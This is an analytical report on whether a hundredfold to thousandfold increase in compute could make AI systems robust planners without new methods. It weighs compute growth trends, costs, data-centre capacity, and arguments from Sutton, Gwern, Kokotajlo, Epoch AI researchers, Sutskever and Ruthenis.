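# How far a hundredfold to thousandfold increase in compute could carry AI planning without new algorithms

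## What the question asks: planning, compute and fixed methods

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, either before acting or while acting. Programs have planned chess moves and delivery routes for decades. Large language models, which learn from text and now write software and carry out errands online, also have to plan, and how well they do so varies a good deal by task. Building them takes enormous amounts of computation (compute), and developers have used more each year. Some forecasters expect AI systems to become good planners if existing methods get 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Others think these methods lack something that more compute won't provide, and a third group expects the compute to help mainly by making new methods work.

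People disagree about this partly over facts and partly because they mean different things by planning, compute and especially "existing methods".

### A truck, a package and two cities

Suppose a truck is in city B and has to fetch a package from city A. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the locations of the truck and the package. The truck can be in two places and the package in three (A, B or aboard the truck), so there are six states. An *action* turns one state into another, and most actions have conditions. The driver can always drive to the other city, but can load the package only if the truck is in the same city as the package. The *goal* is a condition that the final state must meet, in this case that the package is in B. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that ends with the goal met. Here the driver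 first drives to A, because the package can't be loaded from B, then loads it, drives back to B and unloads it.

A program can solve this by *search*, which means trying possible action sequences in a model of the world before choosing one. With six states, it has very few sequences to try.

*Robust planning* is planning that still works on longer problems, in unfamiliar settings and after something goes wrong. With ten packages instead of one, the truck puzzle grows from six states to 2 × 3¹⁰, or 118,098. A planner that relied on having seen many delivery puzzles may fail if the puzzle adds a ferry that sails only with two packages aboard, or replaces the words "truck" and "load" with random strings. If the road closes while the truck is halfway to A, the planner has to detect that its plan no longer works and make a new one from the truck's current position. A company could not leave its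 deliveries to a system that handled only the two-city version. Outside puzzles, the planner is also not given a list of states and actions. An AI agent repairing a large program, for example, has to find out for itself what the situation is.

### Where extra compute can go

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications on a computer chip. The totals are so large that they need powers of ten, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 100 to 1,000 times more compute is two to three orders of magnitude. *Training compute* is the number of calculations a computer performs while training a model (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026, *AI leaders say they want transparency*).

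Most training starts with *pre-training*. The developer feeds a neural network a huge body of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing what this process produces. More compute at this stage allows developers to train a larger network on more text. They track the result with a number called the loss, which falls as the network gets better at predicting text it has not seen.

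The next stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the outcomes, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, at this stage, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer. For example, a model that had read thousands of descriptions of deliveries in pre-training might attempt deliveries in RL and be scored on whether the package arrived. Extra compute allows more and longer attempts.

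The last place compute can go is *test-time compute*, which is used on a single problem after training is over. A *classical planner*, a program that searches for a plan in a formally described problem without any language model, uses nearly all its compute at this stage. A language model can use test-time compute by writing out longer reasoning before it answers, or by making many attempts and picking the best. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) makes a distinction that matters for a thousandfold increase. Some methods improve with more compute per task only up to the most that the model used on any task in training. Others keep improving past that point, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation" and considers a recent development that the labs are still mastering.

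Compute used in one of these places is a poor substitute for compute used in another. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on data that Anthropic released in December 2026, compares the pre-training loss of several OpenAI models with their general ability. The ability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks which the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI maintains. GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. OpenAI had trained o1 with a lot of RL and taught it to reason at length. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better, with a loss of 0.876, but scores only 137. The index measures general ability and is weak evidence about planning in particular, but anyone who promises results from more compute has to say where the compute would go.

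Increasing training compute a thousandfold is an industrial project of many years. The same increase in test-time compute raises the cost of solving a one-dollar problem to a thousand dollars, which people can already pay for a few valuable problems.

### Three meanings of "without algorithmic advances"

An *algorithmic advance* is a change of method that gives better results for the same compute, or results the old method did not reach. People rule out such advances in at least three ways.

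This report uses *fixed methods* in the strict sense that the architecture (the layout of the network), the training objective and the training recipe stay the same, and only the amount of compute changes.

Fixing the algorithms doesn't settle how to treat data, because a larger pre-training run needs more text, and somebody has to choose it. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data over those years reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. A forecast that holds only architectures and optimisers fixed, and lets data quality keep rising, therefore still includes the larger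 source of progress. However, the experiment's budget was about fifty million times smaller than that of the largest known training run, and the proportions could well be different at that scale. The same problem arises in RL, where writing ten thousand new practice tasks leaves the learning algorithm unchanged but adds more than compute.

A looser meaning allows developers to combine known methods in new ways and scale them up together. A developer could join a language model to a search program, or run RL for far longer on planning tasks, using only published techniques. This matters because some techniques help much only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, might reduce the compute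 needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. The looser meaning lets a developer adopt this technique when scaling up and gain the factor of 4, which keeping the old recipe would rule out.

The loosest reading of the question includes anything researchers would discover by experimenting with the extra compute. This is close to what the labs do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find out which training recipes work. It cites the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who explains that a lab wants to be sure of the algorithm before committing to a long and expensive training run. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it, even though the size of any single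 training run has become a poor guide to what the model can do.

A forecaster can answer "yes" to the loosest meaning of the question and "no" to the strict one without contradiction. Much of the argument between optimists and sceptics looks different once each side says which meaning it is using.

The starting date matters just as much, because "existing methods" changed between 2020 and early 2025 and have changed again since. In 2020, building a language model essentially meant pre-training it. By early 2025, the leading labs were adding large amounts of RL to produce models that reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first such models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning, which include those built with the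 methods of 2020.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted a line with one bend to loss figures that OpenAI had just published. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Published data are not enough to determine how much of the faster fall came from bigger runs and how much from better methods. At Anthropic, at least, algorithmic progress seems to have driven most of the growth in capability over the past few years, according to a statement by Kaplan reported by 机器之心.

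Past growth in compute doesn't show what compute alone would do for planning either, because methods changed along with it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, more than the increase considered here. But nobody has trained a model with 2020 methods at 2026 scale to see how well it would plan.

### How much compute, how soon and at what price

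The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025. A hundred times that is about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and a thousand times is about 5 × 10²⁹.

The baseline is uncertain because companies seldom publish their figures. Ritchie and colleagues note that indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more, which is half the distance to a thousandfold increase, counted in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 of 2025 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels the number "speculative". In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate these figures, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often much less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points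 out that McCandlish's figure includes RL. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov reads "most" as allowing that Anthropic's largest models used more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next, still larger model, whose pre-training the company has postponed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4.

Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take log 100 / log 5 = 2.9 years and a thousandfold increase 4.3 years. Counting from December 2026, compute would reach those levels in late 2029 and early 2031.

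In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. If compute rises fivefold a year while cost rises 3.5-fold, a dollar buys 5 / 3.5 = 1.43 times as much compute each year as the year before. This is close to Epoch AI's separate finding that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The table uses a round starting cost of $500 million and a continued 1.43-fold yearly rise in compute per dollar.

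| Growth in training compute per year | Years to 100× | Years to 1,000× | Cost of the 100× run | Cost of the 1,000× run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (the trend since 2020) | 2.9 | 4.3 | $18 billion | $108 billion |
| 3× | 4.2 | 6.3 | $11 billion | $53 billion |
| 2.5× | 5.0 | 7.5 | $8 billion | $34 billion |
| 1.43× (budget never grows) | 12.9 | 19.4 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The middle rows are probably more realistic, one reason being that part of the past growth came from longer training runs, which cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that run lengths have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and that longer runs account for about a third of all scaling since 2018. It also estimates that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit the frontier will reach around 2027. A lab that starts later, with better chips and algorithms, can still finish first, and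 labs also need time after pre-training to turn the model into a product. In a 2025 podcast with Sevilla, a fellow Epoch AI researcher, Edelman expected growth to drop to between 2.5-fold and threefold a year once runs stop getting longer. Both still thought a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 was likely. They called that a thousandfold step from the models of the day, though measured from Grok 4 it is a factor of 200.

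Chip supply points to similar rates. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A leading lab can increase its compute faster than this for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing. Epoch AI expects that to end within a few years, after which the labs' compute can grow only about as fast as chip production.

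The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, Epoch AI estimates. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a nine-month training run (about 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds) used all of Colossus 2 at 40% of that rate, it would perform 1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.4 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 28 times the training compute of Grok 4. Meta's planned Hyperion site, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could provide about 70 times Grok 4's compute over the same period. The hundredfold run needs some 5.3 million H100-equivalents for nine months, which is close to what companies have already announced. The thousandfold run needs 53 million, or fourteen Hyperions, though a developer could spread the work over several sites.

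Larger runs need more power and capital as well as more chips. Epoch AI puts Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, built for Anthropic, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. At those rough ratios, the hundredfold run would need about 8 gigawatts and $260 billion of equipment and buildings, and the thousandfold run about 83 gigawatts and $2.6 trillion. Better chips will reduce both the power and the capital needed, perhaps severalfold by the time anyone attempts such a run. These sums are much larger than those in the table because they cover the full price of the equipment and buildings, while the table counts only the cost of using the machines for the months of the run. A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Total capital spending on AI is already approaching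 $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that the buildout could accelerate much further without "dramatic economic changes".

These figures start from Grok 4, the largest known training run. A capable 2026 Claude model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a hundredfold increase from there would be less than 10²⁸ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could supply in nine months with its current chips.

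## The case that more compute would be enough

People who expect more compute to produce good planners usually start from the history of AI rather than from planning itself. Many problems in AI seemed to need some special insight until simple methods on bigger computers solved them, and these people expect planning to be solved the same way.

### Search, learning and the scaling hypothesis

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton, is the best-known version of this history. In 1997 a chess program used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had been trying to program in a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written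 knowledge about words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges. Each time, the knowledge that researchers built in helped for a while and then held the program back, and the breakthrough came from a method that could use far more compute. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep using more compute indefinitely.

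Chess and Go are planning problems, so their history is relevant, but it's hard to turn into a forecast. Sutton compares rival methods over decades in which compute grew enormously, and doesn't estimate what another factor of 1,000 would achieve. The winning methods were also often new. Running the early edge-detecting programs on a thousand times more compute would have scaled up the wrong method. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply posted about a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked that the essay suited many newer entrants to the field, who would rather use more compute to train networks than design specialised structure. But convolution, which Sutton credits for the success in vision, is a structure that someone designed.

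Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, makes a bolder claim about neural networks. Gwern wrote it in response to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that May. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. Gwern attributes a weaker form to the AI lab DeepMind, in which scale matters but researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each of the brain's main functions. Only the strong form supports the view that more compute would be enough without new algorithms.

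Gwern argues that predicting text can teach a network to plan, based on how its prediction error falls during training. An untrained network needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings that down to about 5, and learning which words go together brings it to about 2. After that the gains are small and harder to get. Always picking the right pronoun for a named person, instead of guessing, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. People manage about 0.7 bits, and Gwern argues that the last few tenths contain the difficult material, such as cause and effect, or a dinner scene in which a dozen characters scheme against each other. A network has to follow the schemes to predict what the characters will say. Small networks can rely on memorised shortcuts, but with enough varied text the shortcuts take up more room than the real procedure, and training settles on the procedure.

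The essay also gives a formula from the GPT-3 results, in which loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.048. A hundredfold increase in compute would therefore multiply the loss by 100^−0.048 = 0.80, and a thousandfold increase would multiply it by 0.72. Gwern asks what abilities a reduction of nearly 30% would bring and answers "I don't know." It is still hard to forecast planning ability from loss, because models with nearly equal loss, such as GPT-4o and o1, can differ widely in ability.

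Gwern sketched the kind of system that might follow: a network 100 times larger than GPT-3, trained on 100 times as much data, at the core of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks such as coding. According to an editor's note from October 2025, this is roughly what happened. The prediction was good, but it involves a ten-thousandfold increase in training compute, which grows with network size times data. It also adds reinforcement learning and planning in the style of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program, to the language model, so it fits only the looser meaning of "no algorithmic advances".

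### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) tried to separate compute from ideas with a thought experiment. In 2016, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas they really had up to 2020, but a project that used 10²³ FLOP in our world, as GPT-3 did, can now use 10³⁵. Kokotajlo asks what they could build by the end of 2020.

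Kokotajlo describes five systems, two of which recognisably plan. One of these, OmegaStar, is a version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, made ten million times larger to match the size of a human brain. It trains on all 30,000 games in the online store Steam, with as much practice on each as AlphaStar had on StarCraft II. It is meant to learn skills that work across many games.

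The other is Amp(GPT-7), a language model with almost a million times as many parameters as GPT-3. Users write a library of instructions for it, including one that generates a plan for a given goal. Developers then chain these instructions into "bureaucracies" that split up tasks, write notes for later steps and carry out plans in a continual loop. They run 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million steps each, copy and vary the best, and repeat for 50,000 generations.

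The remaining three use other kinds of brute-force search. Crystal Nights evolves intelligent creatures in a simulated world, Skunkworks evolves engineering designs in detailed simulations, and Neuromorph adjusts rough simulations of a scanned brain until one of them does something intelligent.

Kokotajlo gave a 90% probability that this world would get transformative AI within the five years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He would have said 99% if he had not allowed for other people's views and unknown problems. After arguing with readers, he lowered his estimate from 90% to 80%. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting report, which had prompted the exercise, implied about 50%. None of these estimates is specifically about planning, but an AI that could transform the economy would almost certainly have to plan well.

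In a review posted beneath *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a reader complains that the examples describe the inputs but leave the outputs to the imagination. The reviewer points out that GPT-3's actual budget could have paid for a small version of Amp, with 10,000 steps per run, about 1,600 bureaucracies and 1,600 generations. Why should 50,000 generations work if 1,600 don't? Kokotajlo replied that he could argue from scaling laws and AlphaStar's results, but that the post had no room for those arguments. That is a fair excuse for a thought experiment, but the 90% figure therefore rests mostly on intuition.

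A commenter on Shimi, Collman and Perret (2021), *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, raises another objection, which is directly about planning. A StarCraft game takes thousands of actions, while winning a war might take billions. If a system has to practise on tasks as long as those it will face, OmegaStar needs several more orders of magnitude of compute. Kokotajlo expects practice on many games of thousands of steps to get a system a long way towards billion-step plans. Reinforcement learning results can partly test this disagreement about long-horizon training.

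### From a trillion to a thousand

A thousandfold increase is a billion times smaller than the fairy's gift. Shimi and colleagues found the five systems worrying but saw no reason to expect anything similar from a smaller increase. One of them used money as an analogy, asking why a way to make something with 10¹² dollars should suggest that it can be made with 10⁶.

Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Someone who hears that a bridge is being built nearby might think it could need anything from a hundred tons of steel to a billion. If they then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they will rule out the huge figures and consider all the smaller ones more likely, including the very small ones. In the same way, ruling out "more than twelve orders of magnitude" of extra compute should make three or six more likely.

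A commenter replied that this depends on why you believed the small figures. If you give a 20% chance that approach X works with little compute, learning that approach Y would work with a trillion times more gives you no evidence about X, and your 20% should stay about where it was. So evidence about brute force at enormous scale helps the case for a factor of 1,000 only if the same mechanism would produce success at both scales.

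The commenter's argument is stronger for small increases, and Kokotajlo partly agrees. He writes that the post could have made much the same point with six extra orders of magnitude but not with three, because "those numbers would be too small". He holds that someone who gives an 80% chance that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough should give at least 50% to nine and perhaps 25% to six. To show how heavily a reluctant reader could weight the high end, he also drew a distribution with a 1% chance that one order of magnitude is what it takes, 2% for two, 3% for three and so on, which adds up to 6% for a thousandfold increase. Spreading his 25% evenly over the first six orders instead gives a thousandfold increase about 12%.

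However, those percentages are for increases over 2020 levels of compute. Grok 4 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, so the first thousandfold increase has already happened. Another would bring the total to roughly a million times GPT-3's compute, where Kokotajlo's estimate is 25% or more. Better methods since 2020 should raise it further, because in this framework new ideas reduce the compute that success requires. Robust planning is also easier to achieve than transforming the world. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's intuitions should therefore consider the next thousandfold increase considerably more likely to be enough than the last one, though no experiment supports any of these percentages.

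### The argument from solved problems

A more recent argument comes from a March 2025 Epoch AI podcast in which Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who both worked there at the time, tried to work out why they disagreed so much about the future. Barnett expected economic growth to exceed 5% a year within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected that to take about 35. Barnett raised the argument, which he had heard from people who expect advanced AI soon and considered plausible but vague.

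The argument starts from the premise that AI has only a limited number of broad abilities to master before it can do everything people do. It mastered game playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. All of these had looked hard. Barnett says he would not have predicted the fluency of language models before he saw it. He also mentions GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, on which models went from little better than guessing to beating the graduate students within about a year. The second premise is that few abilities remain, perhaps three or four. One of them is "agency", which Erdil describes as executing long plans and adapting them when circumstances change. That is close to robust planning. On this view, AI should master agency soon too, because it mastered each of the others within a few years and compute is still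 growing fast.

Erdil replied that the earlier successes had taken about nine orders of magnitude of growth in compute, which Barnett agreed was a very good point. Those successes covered three domains, or one for every three orders of magnitude. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add two thirds of a domain and a thousandfold increase would add one. Erdil expected compute to grow by a little over three orders of magnitude by 2030, "maybe" enough for one more domain.

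That domain might not be planning. Erdil guessed that long context (keeping track of very long documents or conversations) or a real grasp of images and video would come before agency. His reasoning draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines. Chess programs needed about five orders of magnitude of extra computing and better software to go from club player to world champion. People whose brains are nearly the same size differ by that much, which suggests that evolution never optimised humans for chess. It probably did optimise them for everyday practical competence, where people differ much less, so that may be harder for a machine to match. Erdil says this tendency has exceptions.

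Erdil also doubts the premise that few abilities remain. Someone could have said in 2010 that only one or two things were left to figure out, and each success since then has drawn attention to abilities that nobody had listed. In one of Erdil's examples, a small planning problem, a model can look through ten files, one of which contains a password worth $3, and opening each file costs $1. Finding the password takes about five files on average, so the sensible plan is to open none. Models in early 2025 usually started opening files. Barnett expected problems of this kind to be solved within a few years, and Erdil expected them to take longer.

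Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion or more tokens (word fragments) showing models making and carrying out plans could easily turn the models of the day into competent agents. No such data existed, and nobody knew what it would cost to produce. Barnett suggested training a model on recordings of people at work until it succeeds some of the time, then letting it practise by reinforcement learning and training it on its successful attempts. Erdil called this the most promising route he could see. It is also the most concrete way that compute might be turned into planning ability, since most of the cost after the initial recordings is computation. It assumes that someone can tell which attempts succeeded, and that what a model learns on the practice tasks transfers to other work.

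Tamay Besiroglu, who had also worked at Epoch AI and was starting a company with Erdil, gave a similar count in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Over roughly the last ten years, a major capability had arrived about every three years, or every three orders of magnitude. An AI that can do any remote job might need three more capabilities: coherence over very long tasks, agency, and full understanding of images and sound. At the old rate, those would take nine more orders of magnitude of compute. Besiroglu thought there might be only three or four orders of magnitude left before AI took up a sizeable share of world output.

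Patel objected that the latest steps had needed little additional compute. Turning a pre-trained model into a chatbot took perhaps 1% more, and reinforcement learning for reasoning was still a small share of the total in early 2025, so he questioned why agency should require 1,000 times as much. Besiroglu answered that reasoning seemed to need little compute only because developers had already trained the underlying model, and that in 2015 reasoning would have seemed an insurmountable problem. Both can be right, because the last step can take little compute even when everything before it took a lot. It remains an open question whether today's models already contain most of what planning needs. Erdil warned that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, had also looked like a base to build on, and that attempts to extend it to mathematics had not gone well.

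Erdil takes the compute argument seriously. Assuming the compute-centred view of progress is basically right, he gave a 20 to 25% chance that AI would match the human brain by 2030, with training runs of around 10³⁰ FLOP. He lowered this to about 15% to allow for the possibility that the view is wrong. One reason for doubt is that a human brain may use only about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn what it knows. Until 2022 or so, people could blame AI's shortcomings on a lack of compute. But training Grok 4 took about 500 times the brain estimate, so current methods must be much less efficient than the brain.

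Erdil's 10³⁰ FLOP is only twice a thousandfold increase over Grok 4, but his 15% needs two adjustments before it applies to planning with fixed methods. The figure should be higher for planning, because matching the brain is a much higher bar than planning well. But his forecast also allows for new methods, which he expects to be necessary, so the figure should be lower if methods stay fixed.

### How much weight the count can bear

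The count depends on what qualifies as a domain. Reasoning models are language models with further training, so one could treat language and reasoning as a single success. On the other hand, deep learning also transformed image and speech recognition, which Barnett and Besiroglu leave out. With nine orders of magnitude in total, the choice changes the yield by a factor of two and a half:

| Domains counted | Orders of magnitude per domain | Domains from 100× | Domains from 1,000× |
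|---|---|---|---|
| Two: games; language and reasoning together | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Three: games, language, reasoning | 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Five: images, speech, games, language, reasoning | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The increase in compute needed to get from one domain to the next was also uneven. Gwern notes that GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that taught itself Go. If nine orders of magnitude separate AlexNet from Grok 4, about five and a half of them came between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and only a third of one between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. An analyst extrapolating from the earlier rate in 2017 would have expected language to need several more orders of magnitude.

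Even with an agreed list, three cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If breakthroughs arrive at random, with a constant average number per order of magnitude of compute (a Poisson process), three in nine orders give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the true average over nine orders. A thousandfold increase, or three orders, would then bring an average of 0.2 to 2.9 breakthroughs.

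The same model gives a rough probability for planning. If three domains remain and each is equally likely to fall next, planning falls at an average rate of one ninth per order of magnitude of compute. The chance that it falls is then 1 − e^(−2/9), or 20%, within a hundredfold increase and 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28%, within a thousandfold increase. Using the confidence interval instead of the average widens the 28% to a range of 7% to 62%, without accounting for doubt about the list of domains.

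A larger problem is that the methods changed each time. Progress in Go came from self-play combined with search, in language from large networks trained to predict text, and in mathematics from reinforcement learning on top of those networks. With a thousand times more compute, AlphaGo Zero would still have played only Go. The rate of one domain per three orders of magnitude reflects both more compute and a decade of new methods, so we can't tell from it how much of that progress would have come from compute alone.

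## The case that something in the methods is missing

Sceptics doubt that a thousand times more compute would make today's models robust planners, though few deny that it would improve them. They think the models lack something specific, but disagree about what it is. The disagreement matters because more compute could make up for some of the proposed gaps and not for others.

### Skills that stay close to the training tasks

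Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. During the age of scaling, companies knew that putting more data and compute into pre-training would produce a better model, so the investment carried little risk. But text is finite, and the computers are already very big. Sutskever granted that another hundredfold increase would make a difference, but he didn't believe that "everything would be transformed".

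Sutskever's main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He describes a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model's fix introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that out, the next fix brings back the first. Yet the same model gets excellent scores on hard programming tests. To explain this, Sutskever imagines a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and a classmate who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the classmate to have the better career. He compares today's models to the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train on all of them. He also suspects that labs often base their reinforcement learning tasks on the benchmarks they hope to do well on. If he is right, a hundred times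 more practice of this kind would mostly make models better at the kinds of tests they already do well on.

In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025), who writes on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar view earlier and in more detail. Ruthenis pictures a model's abilities as scattered points in the space of possible problems, each with a small neighbourhood around it. The points are problems whose solutions were in the training data. This would explain why a model can do one task and fail at a very similar one, when any person who could do the first could do both. Reinforcement learning adds points where a program can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. Ruthenis expects it to produce tools that are reliable in those settings but fail elsewhere.

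On this account, planning suffers most, because the longer a task runs, the further it moves from anything in the training data and the harder it becomes to describe with memorised templates. Ruthenis describes the missing ability as staying on target across "long inferential distances". A larger model still goes off target, but later in the task, because it has more templates.

In the discussion that followed, a reader argued that practice in many varied environments should teach a general skill of pursuing goals. Ruthenis expected some transfer, but thought each model would have a fixed horizon and that the compute needed to extend it would grow steeply, perhaps exponentially. If so, extra compute would keep helping, but by less and less, and the model would never learn a compact procedure that works at any horizon.

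*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, describes a slow scenario in which the same problem arises because nobody knows how to train high-level strategy and taste. A model needs both to choose among the vast number of possible next steps in tasks that take people more than a few hours. The essay lists signs that would count against this scenario, including training methods for mathematics and code starting to work on tasks without clear right answers, and agents planning coherently for several hours and adapting as they go.

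### How those predictions have fared

Ruthenis attached dates and model names to the argument, so much of it can now be tested. The worst predictions were about mathematics. Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would probably not lead to "math being solved", and that reports of AI models innovating on their own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Ruthenis did better on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and mostly expected models to beat it by the end of 2025. Models did not beat its toughest tier, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, until September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

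Ruthenis wrote that if mathematics were solved, this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Famous problems remain open, but results this strong still cast doubt on his other forecasts.

Another failed forecast came from Ruthenis, who predicted that GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring nothing "paradigm-shifting", assuming they would use roughly 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-6 was clearly a big step, but OpenAI seems to have reached it with far less compute than Ruthenis assumed, and with a lot more reinforcement learning and better methods. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and the largest known run, Grok 4's, took only about 25 times as much. We still don't know what 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would do with GPT-4's methods, and Ruthenis could be right that it would disappoint.

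In software, AI has also progressed faster than cautious forecasters expected. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores predictions its author made in mid-January, including one for the software time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. By early March, that prediction was clearly too low. This is one sign that the slow scenario is wrong, at least for work that a program can check.

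Outside such work the record is mixed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, much as Ruthenis predicted. But Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts in *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose which experiments to run, and it used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Ruthenis's claim that models cannot recognise promising research now looks too strong. AI research is, however, unusually close to what the labs train their models to do, so it is an easy test of whether skills spread.

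Sutskever's claim remains untested because no lab is known to have trained a model with 100 times the compute of the largest run of 2025. He also expected pre-training to run out of data eventually. That doesn't seem to have happened yet, since OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen faster in 2026 than before.

### Learning before the task is over

In his interview, Sutskever discusses a problem that gets worse as plans get longer. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps, produces a solution and gets a score. The model learns nothing until the attempt is over, when training uses the score to adjust every step. If the attempt fails because of one bad decision near the start, training also discourages the sensible steps that followed.

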